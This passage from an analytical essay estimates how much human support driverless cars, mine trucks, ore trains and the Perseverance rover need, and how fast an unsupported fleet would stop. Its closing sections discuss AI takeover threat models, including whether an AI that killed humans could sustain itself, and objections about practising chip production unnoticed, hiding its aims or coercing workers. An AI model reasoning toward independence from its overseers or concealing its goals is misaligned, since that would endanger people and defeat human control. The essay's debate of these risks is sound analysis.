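But a company can't ignore minor crashes, because they often immobilise driverless vehicles. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party did. This is surprising, because the automated vehicle is usually the stationary one that gets hit. Jang attributes the difference to companies recovering any vehicle that can't resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight. On an abandoned road, each of these vehicles would stay where it stopped and might block the road for the rest of the fleet.

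### Two races across the Mojave Desert

Removing traffic doesn't necessarily make a route easy to drive. On March 13, 2004, DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of the Mojave Desert, with $1 million for the fastest to finish within ten hours. No vehicle finished, and the best one travelled 7.4 miles, about 5 percent of the route.

DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004) records why each vehicle failed. The leader left the route on a mountain bend and got caught on a bank of earth. Another vehicle stopped on a steep hill because it didn't apply enough throttle. One drove through a fence and couldn't get back, one became tangled in wire, and another kept backing away from bushes until it could go no further. The closest thing to a traffic problem was at mile 6, where officials paused a vehicle to let a recovery truck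 pass, but it was a football-sized rock that stopped the vehicle after it set off again.

Several failures had little to do with the desert. One vehicle's brakes locked before it left the start area, and another turned over at its first sharp corner. The race results therefore reflect the poor quality of the vehicles as well as the difficulty of the route.

The vehicles improved very quickly. DARPA's *Report to Congress* (2006) describes a second race, held over 132 miles on October 8, 2005. Five of the 23 vehicles finished, and Stanford University's was the fastest, averaging 19.1 mph. All but two of the 23 went further than the best vehicle of 2004, although half of the field covered 26 miles or less. In the 19 months between the races, engineers had solved many of the problems that defeated every team in the first, much as Motional's engineers later did with static obstacles.

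The 2005 vehicles drove themselves, but people had prepared the race for them. DARPA surveyed several possible routes, closed the area to the teams more than two months ahead, and set speeds for different parts of the course. It gave the teams the exact route two hours before their start, so the vehicles never had to determine whether a road was open. A crew with a remote stop switch followed each vehicle. At the qualifying event, the teams had worked more than 12 hours a day to fix breakdowns and damage.

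These results are more than twenty years old, and sensors and software have improved a great deal since then, so they don't show how often a current vehicle would get stuck in the desert. But rocks, slopes and loose wires are still difficult for reasons unrelated to predicting people, and so are the fallen power lines and severe weather in the robotaxi incidents described earlier.

### Hazards that nobody clears

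Drivers informally help keep roads open. They report fallen trees, drag branches out of the way and push broken-down cars onto the shoulder. A navigation service can also infer that a road is open if hundreds of phones have moved along it at normal speed in the past hour. An abandoned road provides no such data, so a vehicle may have to go there to find out whether it is open.

Whether the road becomes harder depends on what share of the problems people cause and how fast other hazards build up after people leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet makes 100 stops per 10,000 miles, 60 caused by people and 40 by fixed hazards such as fallen trees and dead signals. If people leave, 40 stops remain. If fixed hazards then become 2.5 times as common, the fleet is back to 100 stops.

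| Fixed hazards compared with today | Stops per 10,000 miles without people |
|---|---|
| Same number | 40 |
| 2 times as many | 80 |
| 2.5 times as many | 100 |
| 5 times as many | 200 |

The break-even point depends on what share of stops people cause and what share fixed hazards cause. If people cause 90 of every 100 stops, fixed hazards have to become ten times as common to cancel the gain from removing human traffic, but if people cause only 20, a 25 percent rise is enough. These shares can also change a great deal. At Motional, static obstacles once accounted for most remote interactions and later for very few. People had probably put many of those obstacles in the road, so some would disappear along with the traffic.

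A simple formula shows how soon the break-even point might come. If λ new hazards appear each day and each lasts W days before somebody clears it, there are λ·W hazards on the road at any time. If people then stop clearing them, the number after t days is:

λ·W + λ·t = λ·W·(1 + t / W)

Hazards are therefore 2.5 times as common as before once crews have been gone for 1.5 times as long as they usually took to clear one. If crews usually removed a fallen tree in two days, fallen trees would reach that level three days after the crews stopped. If they usually filled a pothole in 30 days, potholes would reach it after 45 days. The increase comes sooner on roads where crews cleared hazards quickly, because those roads had fewer hazards to begin with.

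The formula assumes that hazards last forever, but some go away by themselves. If crews pump out a flooded underpass in six hours and it would drain naturally in 24, flooding there without crews levels off at four times its usual amount. The formula also assumes that hazards arrive at a constant rate, but trees may fall in clusters during storms, so no roads might close for weeks and then dozens in a night.

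Counting stops can also overstate the delay people cause, because a pedestrian or delivery van usually moves on sooner than an obstacle such as a fallen tree is cleared. If each of the 60 stops caused by people lasts one minute and each of the other 40 lasts 30 minutes, people cause 60 percent of the stops but only 5 percent of the lost time. In that case, removing people from the roads would save very little time, even before any hazards built up.

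A fleet that shares map updates, as Waymo's does, would do better than the example suggests. Each fallen tree would stop only the first vehicle to reach it, not every vehicle on that road. The number of stops would depend mainly on how often new hazards appeared, though detours around old ones would make trips longer. Sharing would help least when a few vehicles were spread over a large region.

Detours are also easier to find in a city than on a long-distance route. It is a well-known mathematical result that random blockages on a very large square grid of streets leave most places connected until about half of the blocks are impassable. A highway has fewer alternatives. If each mile independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being blocked, a 200-mile route is completely clear 82 percent of the time. At 1 in 100, that falls to 13 percent. An abandoned road network would therefore probably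 become unusable for long-distance trucks well before it did for city robotaxis.

### The first days and the later years

An abandoned road would be easiest for an ADS soon after people left. Human traffic would be gone, but the lanes and signs people had maintained would still match the prior map, and most signals might still have power. This assumes an orderly departure, since a panicked evacuation could leave cars standing in every lane from the first day.

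Later, the number and kinds of hazards would change. Leaves would cover lane markings and clog drains, causing more floods. Snow would stay on the road until it melted. After some years, the road surface would break up, plants would grow through it, and water would weaken bridges and embankments. A vehicle could still use its old map to locate itself from buildings, but the map would be a poor guide to where it could drive. Cameras and lidar can detect a tree across the road, but they may not reveal that a bridge can no longer carry a truck. Today engineers inspect bridges, and the ADS relies on those inspections without having any record of them.

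A company could measure part of this change by running the same vehicles for a year on a closed network of disused roads. Crews would clear half of the network and leave the other half alone, and the company would compare how often vehicles became stuck in each. Because neither half would have human traffic, the comparison would separate the effect of maintenance from the effect of other drivers.

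An automated-only road avoids this decline because the crews stay. Mines already come close to this, since they control which vehicles enter. We can estimate the effect on crashes from the IIHS figures. Waymo's cars were, or may have been, the main contributor to ten crashes in 50 million miles, or 0.2 per million. If every other vehicle drove as safely, each would cause at most 0.2 crashes per million miles and be involved in about another 0.2 caused by others. The total of 0.4 is less than a third of Waymo's present rate and about a tenth of the human rate.

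The estimate assumes that automated vehicles cause no more crashes with each other than with people, which isn't certain because vehicles with the same software could make the same mistake at the same time. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes between Cruise cars in the spring of 2023. Vehicles that shared their plans should be able to avoid most such crashes.

An automated-only road would probably be easier for an AI than an ordinary one, as long as people maintained it. Road crews currently serve everybody, so it is reasonable to leave them out when counting the human support that a fleet needs. If only driverless vehicles used the road, the people who cut up fallen trees and inspected bridges would belong in that count, even if no robotaxi or trucking company employed them.

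## How operators manage where people are scarce, and how long redesign takes

Robotaxi companies work in cities where they can easily hire mechanics, cleaners and tow crews. If they use people only because labour is cheap, operators should use far fewer people where labour is expensive, and find ways to do without them where nobody can go. Driverless trucks and trains in the Pilbara, a remote mining region of Western Australia, test the first prediction, and NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars tests the second.

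### Haul trucks in the Pilbara

Nobody lives permanently at Greater Nammuldi, Rio Tinto's iron ore mine. The site has about 400 workers at any one time, who fly in for four to eight days, according to the BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks*. An hour of work there costs far more than the wage, because somebody also has to transport, house and feed the worker.

More than 50 driverless trucks, each able to carry 300 tonnes, follow set courses around the mine. When the BBC visited, Rio Tinto had over 360 of them across its Pilbara mines, about 84 percent of its trucks there. Evans's *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* put the share at more than 90 percent in August 2026. Controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, each watch over roughly 25 trucks. Putting a driver in every cab would take 25 people at a time, so remote supervision cuts that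 number by about 96 percent.

Other people remain at the mine. For *From truck driver to systems engineer*, Pascoe et al. (2023) interviewed 25 employees at a Western Australian site with driverless trucks. Their remaining work included building virtual models of the mine, clearing objects that the trucks had detected, and calling trucks in to be loaded. The first two tasks closely resemble the mapping and assistance that robotaxis need. People also recover stuck trucks. AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that two trucks at one mine stopped, as they should, when a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed. Two operators went to recover the trucks by hand, but the trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators tried to board.

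Rio Tinto's labour is expensive, but its control room does not appear to use fewer staff hours per mile than Waymo's remote assistance. If haul trucks average 15 mph, including loading time, one controller overseeing 25 trucks covers 375 miles in an hour, or 2.7 controller-hours per 1,000 miles. At 10 mph, it would be 4 hours. Waymo uses about 2.9 hours of remote assistance per 1,000 miles. The jobs differ, since Rio Tinto's controllers also coordinate production, but the comparison gives no sign that high wages have pushed remote work toward zero.

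One reason may be that even Pilbara labour costs little relative to the tonnage it moves. Rio Tinto's driverless Komatsu trucks had moved over 4.8 billion tonnes in 8.9 million operating hours by the time the company received its 300th, according to AlCircle's *Rio Tinto welcomes 300th Komatsu autonomous haulage truck at Pilbara operations, WA*. That is about 540 tonnes per truck-hour, or 13,500 tonnes an hour for the 25 trucks under one controller. If a controller costs $100 an hour, the company pays less than one cent per tonne for that work, so it has almost no financial reason to find out whether the trucks could run without any controllers.

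Safety and productivity, as well as wages, influenced which jobs Rio Tinto automated. Matthew Holcz, who runs its Pilbara mines, told the BBC that safety was the biggest reason. He also estimated a productivity gain of about 15 percent. Driverless trucks can work through shift changes and breaks, so removing the driver gets more ore out of each truck as well as saving a salary. Removing a controller in Perth would not make the mines safer or get more ore out of each truck.

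According to Rio Tinto, nobody has lost a job because of automation. Former drivers have become controllers, moved to mines with manual trucks, or learned to operate excavators, loaders and dozers, which still have people in them. In an earlier MIT Technology Review article, a Rio Tinto manager accepted that automation tends to reduce staffing even if it creates some new jobs. Redeployment is also weak evidence of how many people the trucks need, because an expanding company can find other work for drivers it no longer needs.

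### How far the mines changed to suit the trucks

The driverless trucks work inside a gated zone. The company car carrying the BBC's reporter needed high-accuracy GPS and a connection to the mine's control system before it could enter, and a controller had to confirm by radio that the car was visible in the system. The system then drew a virtual bubble around the car, and trucks slowed or stopped to keep clear of it. A screen in the car showed where each truck was about to go.

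Western Australia's mining regulator, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, advises mines to build roads with surfaces and gradients that suit autonomous machines, to consider separate roads for ordinary light vehicles, and to plan where fuel stations and workshops go. Its guidance, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), also lists stopping work in bad weather as one way to avoid a risk.

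A mine that switches to driverless trucks also has to convert much of its other equipment. S&P Global reported that the mining company BHP planned to convert 41 haul trucks and about 180 other pieces of equipment at its South Flank mine, or more than four other machines for every truck. BHP also expected to create up to 60 jobs to run the system.

These changes make the mines a poor test of the effect of wages alone. *OpenMines* (2024), which presents a simulator for truck dispatching, lists simple roads, a controllable environment and high labour costs as the reasons driverless trucks suit mines. A mine with cheap labour and the same roads might also have automated, but later.

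Researchers don't all agree that mines are easy for driverless vehicles. *Scenario Engineering for Autonomous Transportation* (2024) describes city traffic as a structured setting and argues that open-pit mines pose challenges that city traffic doesn't. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of trucks that couldn't handle rough roads, and Robin Burgess-Limerick, who studies human factors in mining at the University of Queensland, told her of trucks losing traction on wet ones. But these are problems with the ground, and a mine can send a grader to smooth a road and doesn't have to deal with strangers who never agreed to its rules.

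### Eighteen years from trial to routine

Rio Tinto began its first trial in 2008. Its driverless trucks took more than four years to move their first 100 million tonnes, then moved another 50 million in one year, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto grows driverless truck fleet*. At the time, the company expected to have 150 such trucks eventually. It passed that number easily, but the fleet took 18 years from the first trial to become more than 90 percent driverless.

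BHP started later and planned to convert South Flank much faster, in the 15 months from June 2022 to September 2023. All 41 trucks there now run without drivers. In late 2025, Hancock Iron Ore finished converting 78 trucks from two manufacturers at its Roy Hill mine. Both companies could buy equipment and copy procedures that others had spent years developing.

Worldwide, the number of driverless haul trucks also grew slowly at first and then rapidly. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) reports 1,070 in 2022 and cites a forecast of just over 1,800 by the end of 2025. Evans puts the actual number for 2025 at more than 3,800. If both counts use the same definition, the number doubled about every 20 months, and the forecast was less than half the actual number. Even so, the head of an American start-up estimated, in InvestMETS's *Automation can advance faster with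 more human input, conference hears*, that only 5 to 10 percent of the world's mine haul trucks were autonomous, perhaps 25 years into the effort.

### A driverless railway

Rio Tinto's ore trains run on an even more controlled route. In July 2018, a driverless train made the first delivery, carrying about 28,000 tonnes of ore 280 km from the Tom Price mine to the port of Cape Lambert while operators in Perth monitored it. Rio Tinto says the system, called AutoHaul, became fully operational in June 2019. The whole project took longer than those 11 months, because development and testing came before the first delivery.

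Rio Tinto's railway has about 200 locomotives, and an average round trip of 800 km takes about 40 hours, including loading and dumping. No driver can work that long, so the company had to support its drivers by taking them by road to and from trains mid-journey. Rio Tinto says driverless trains have removed the need for almost 1.5 million km of this travel a year, which is nearly 19,000 hours in a car at 80 km/h.

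The site needed fewer changes than a mine, because rails already determine where a train goes. Rio Tinto put cameras on the locomotives and at every public crossing so that staff in Perth can watch them. Because a train can't choose a lane or steer around an obstacle, its software has far less to decide than a robotaxi's.

Repairs still bring people to the track. The BBC reports that workers were repairing the front of a broken-down train when an autonomous train ran into the back of it. They got out before the impact. Rio Tinto sent a crew to fix the train where it stood, even though it owns the whole network and labour there is about as expensive as ordinary labour gets. The job is the same as roadside truck repair, which also looked especially hard to automate on public roads.

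### A rover that nobody can reach

No mechanic can visit Perseverance, which landed on Mars in February 2021, so its designers had to remove every task that needs human hands. Its nuclear power source does not need refueling or plugging in, and its wheels and motors must last the whole mission. Signals also take too long to reach Mars for anyone on Earth to drive it directly.

*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had driven 42.3 km by December 2025, more than 90 percent of it autonomously. However, the paper's breakdown by driving mode attributes only 75 percent to the mode in which the rover steers around hazards by itself. For another 23 percent, it followed a path sent from Earth. Up to 60 engineers looked after its driving, robotic arm, sampling equipment and mechanisms.

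If 60 engineers each worked 1,800 hours a year from the landing until December 2025, they spent almost 20,000 hours for each mile the rover drove. Even if only a tenth of their time went on driving, that is nearly 2,000 hours per mile, against 10.6 seconds for Waymo's remote assistants. The comparison is unfair because the rover explores unknown ground for science and nobody could replace it if it got stuck. Engineers could also share most of that work across a thousand identical rovers on a known route. Still, NASA has used far more remote human work where people can't help in person.

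Engineers on Earth remotely fix faults that a mechanic would otherwise repair in a workshop. When at least 46 memory cells in one of the rover's computers became unreliable, they wrote software to avoid the affected parts of the memory. When the brakes risked scraping at the start of a drive, they changed the sequence of brake-release commands. On one 75-metre stretch, the ground was so featureless that the rover's cameras repeatedly failed to track its movement. The engineers relaxed the usual fault protection and required a successful check only every 20 metres, because they knew the rover could free itself after slipping that far.

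They couldn't solve every problem this way. At a sandy slope called Midtoya, the rover lost more than 94 percent of its expected distance to wheel slip, and the scientists chose to go somewhere else. A robotaxi company can't choose a different destination when a passenger wants to go home. NASA can change the service, which the test for residual need doesn't allow.

The engineers themselves became scarce in 2025, for two reasons. A wildfire near the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which runs the mission, forced it to suspend rover operations for 12 days. The rover survived but did no exploring in that time. Over the whole reporting period, 25 members of the robotics team, or 53 percent, left. Because of budget cuts, NASA replaced only 40 percent of them, which implies a team about a third smaller. The rover still set a record for one day's driving, 411.7 metres, in June 2025. Maimone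 and colleagues call the period productive, but they also report that the remaining staff took extra shifts and that longer-term work slowed. The rover evidently did not need all of its original staff to keep moving from day to day.

Software has begun to take over route planning as well. For 28 years, people had chosen the points that each Mars rover drove through. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that a generative AI model had planned from images and slope data, according to NASA. Before sending the commands, engineers still ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. As with remote assistance, planning seems easier to hand over to software than responsibility for checking the plan.

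### What carries over to public roads

The mines and the railway owe much of their success to controlling the sites where they operate. A robotaxi or trucking company has similar control inside its own depot, but not on the street.

| At the mine | In a depot or freight yard | On a public road |
|---|---|---|
| A gate controls who enters | Easy to copy | Only on a reserved road |
| Every vehicle reports its position | Easy to copy | No way to include every car, cyclist and pedestrian |
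| The owner builds roads to suit the machines | Easy to copy | Only a government could |
| Work can stop in bad weather | Possible, with delays | Strands riders and freight |
| Controllers sit far away | Already common | Already common |

The software benefits from the same control. Manufacturers program mine trucks for one particular site, which greatly reduces the technical challenge, according to ARTSA, an industry body for Australian road transport suppliers. A truck that runs only between two freight yards gets part of that advantage because it repeats the same route every day, but it still shares the highway with other traffic.

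At its South Flank mine, BHP had to equip about 180 other machines, all of them under its authority, while Waymo's 4,000 cars share the streets with millions of vehicles that belong to other people.

Mines and railways may be a better guide to how long redesign will take on public roads than to how many staff will be needed. The first company to redesign an operation took well over a decade, even though it had private roads and could tell every driver what to do. BHP came later and planned 15 months for South Flank. On public roads, charging, cleaning and loading could also take a long time to redesign at first and less time later, because a design that works in one depot should work in the next. Repair seems less likely to follow this pattern. Evans lists equipment maintenance among the tasks that are less predictable than haulage and harder to automate, and people still do it at the mines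 and on the railway.

The three cases support the cheap-labour explanation for driving and for any job whose workplace the owner can rebuild, but they don't show total human support approaching zero anywhere. Operators in the Pilbara mostly moved people to cheaper locations or different machines, and NASA's Mars missions used engineers in place of on-site manual workers.

### How fast an unsupported fleet would stop

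A fleet as built means the vehicles, depots and roads that exist today, while a redesigned fleet is what engineers could make if they set out to run all of it without people. The two would differ most clearly if human support ended suddenly.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1,000 driverless trucks each drive 500 miles a day, and a truck stops once every 50,000 miles for a reason that only a person can clear, such as a burst tyre. Together they drive 500,000 miles on the first day and ten of them stop, which is 1 percent. If nobody comes, about 1 percent of the remaining trucks stop each day, so the number still running after t days is:

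N(t) = 1,000 × 0.99^t

About 740 trucks are left after 30 days, 500 after 69 days, 164 after 180 days and 26 after a year. This assumes that a stopped truck never blocks another. On a narrow highway the fleet would shrink faster.

The fleet's life grows only in proportion to the distance trucks travel between stops. If stops were half as frequent, half the fleet would be gone in about 139 days instead of 69. For half of the trucks to last ten years, each would have to average 2.6 million miles between such stops.

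Most fleets would stop before day 69, because other tasks come due much sooner. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (2026) argues that driverless trucks could run almost continuously, limited mainly by refuelling, charging and maintenance. People do all three today. The next table, which also uses invented intervals, treats each task in turn as the only one left undone. For regular tasks, it assumes that the trucks start at evenly spaced points in the cycle, so half of them reach the limit after half the interval.

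| Task nobody does | Assumed interval | Time until half the fleet has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Plugging in an electric truck | Every 300 miles | 7 hours |
| Refuelling a diesel truck | Every 1,000 miles | 1 day |
| Answering a request the truck can't resolve itself | Once per 1,000 miles, at random | 1.4 days |
| Cleaning sensors | Every 5,000 miles | 5 days |
| Clearing a stop at the roadside | Once per 50,000 miles, at random | 69 days |
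| Replacing tyres | Every 100,000 miles | 100 days |

Loading isn't included because an empty truck can still drive, but without it the fleet would stop delivering anything after its current trips. The fleet would also need electricity or fuel, a data network and working computers, all of which have their own human staff.

The shortest interval matters most. A company that automated only the charging of its electric trucks would keep half of them running for about a day longer, until unanswered requests stopped them. A much better tow robot would make no difference until engineers had solved everything above it in the table. This differs from the usual business case, in which each machine has to pay for itself separately.

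Converting a whole fleet to a new design would take years even after the engineering was finished. If a company replaces an eighth of its trucks each year, a new design reaches half the fleet in four years and all of it in eight. Retrofitting can be quicker, as at South Flank, but it can't easily give an old truck wheels that a robot can change. Depots and customers' loading docks would need rebuilding too. A redesign could therefore make a fleet independent of people only if it was complete before they left, because a fleet as built would keep running for only days or weeks without them.

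### Whether an AI would outlast the people who support it

The same distinction matters in a debate about AI and human extinction. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, replies that an AI that killed everyone while society was still much like today's would probably doom itself too.

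Heninger argues that an AI that killed humans would destroy what keeps it running. People run the power plants that supply the electricity grid, and they make replacements for the parts that break. The specialised chips that AI systems run on last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in the heads of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship and experience.

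Heninger considers several objections. An AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI running its own chip factory more easily than one lying about its aims. It could force or persuade the necessary workers to cooperate, but there are many of them and they live all over the world. An AI might also not care whether it survived. Heninger answers that it would then have less reason to kill everyone, though he accepts that murder-suicide remains possible.

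A commenter on the post agrees that an AI would need people for some time after it began to seek power, but complains that Heninger never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways to reduce its difficulties. That seems a fair criticism of any estimate of how long the dependence would last. It applies less to his main point, which concerns existing infrastructure and an AI that hasn't prepared.

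Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has estimated when such preparation might be complete. In January 2026 she defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply, factories and robots they need, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She thinks one might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

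Cotra's definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI can do. If AI could run power plants through robots but companies still employed people to maintain them, the AI population might not be self-sufficient. Even if people did a job only because their labor was cheap, it would still go undone after they died. Cotra doesn't expect this gap between capability and deployment to last, because she thinks AI companies and chip factories will automate their work as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

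In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that AI will do any job a person can do remotely by computer better than the best human experts, probably in the early 2030s. Perhaps a year or two later, she said, such systems could control enough robots to make their own chips, repair the factories and gather the raw materials.

### Robots, tacit knowledge and stranger paths

Cotra defended her forecast against the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), an interview in the magazine Asterisk. Lee sees less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

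Lee and Cotra first disagree about robots. Lee thinks that current humanoid robots can't match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. He is just as worried about energy use, reliability and the cost of repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't economical, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware. If so, the thousands of humanoid robots that factories already produce could become useful fairly suddenly as AI improves.

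Lee uses examples from transport to argue that physical technology spreads slowly. Six years earlier he had expected Starship's pavement delivery robots to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal, but the robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin margins are among the reasons. He adds that Waymo has working technology but will still need years to build cars and get approvals before most taxis are driverless. Cotra instead cites driverless cars as a case where software held back progress more than hardware did.

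Rio Tinto's 18 years in the Pilbara fit Lee's expectation, but the number of driverless haul trucks worldwide then grew more than twice as much as forecasters had expected, which fits Cotra's view that a trend can accelerate once the technology works. Neither discusses mine trucks, though Lee uses mining as an example of work that needs someone on site.

They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on much of this know-how because automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the work badly at first.

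Cotra's last argument is that very intelligent systems might direct people and laboratory equipment to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, instead of relying on humanoid robots. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. The record of trucks, trains and rovers can't settle this, because nobody has built the machines in question.

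Transport plays only a small part in the debate. Heninger's post and Cotra's January essay don't discuss trucks, and nobody in the Asterisk interview estimates how long a driverless fleet would run without people. Lee's most relevant remark is that companies will probably automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, for example to unload a self-driving truck. Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of work behind AI and track how many people it still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today.
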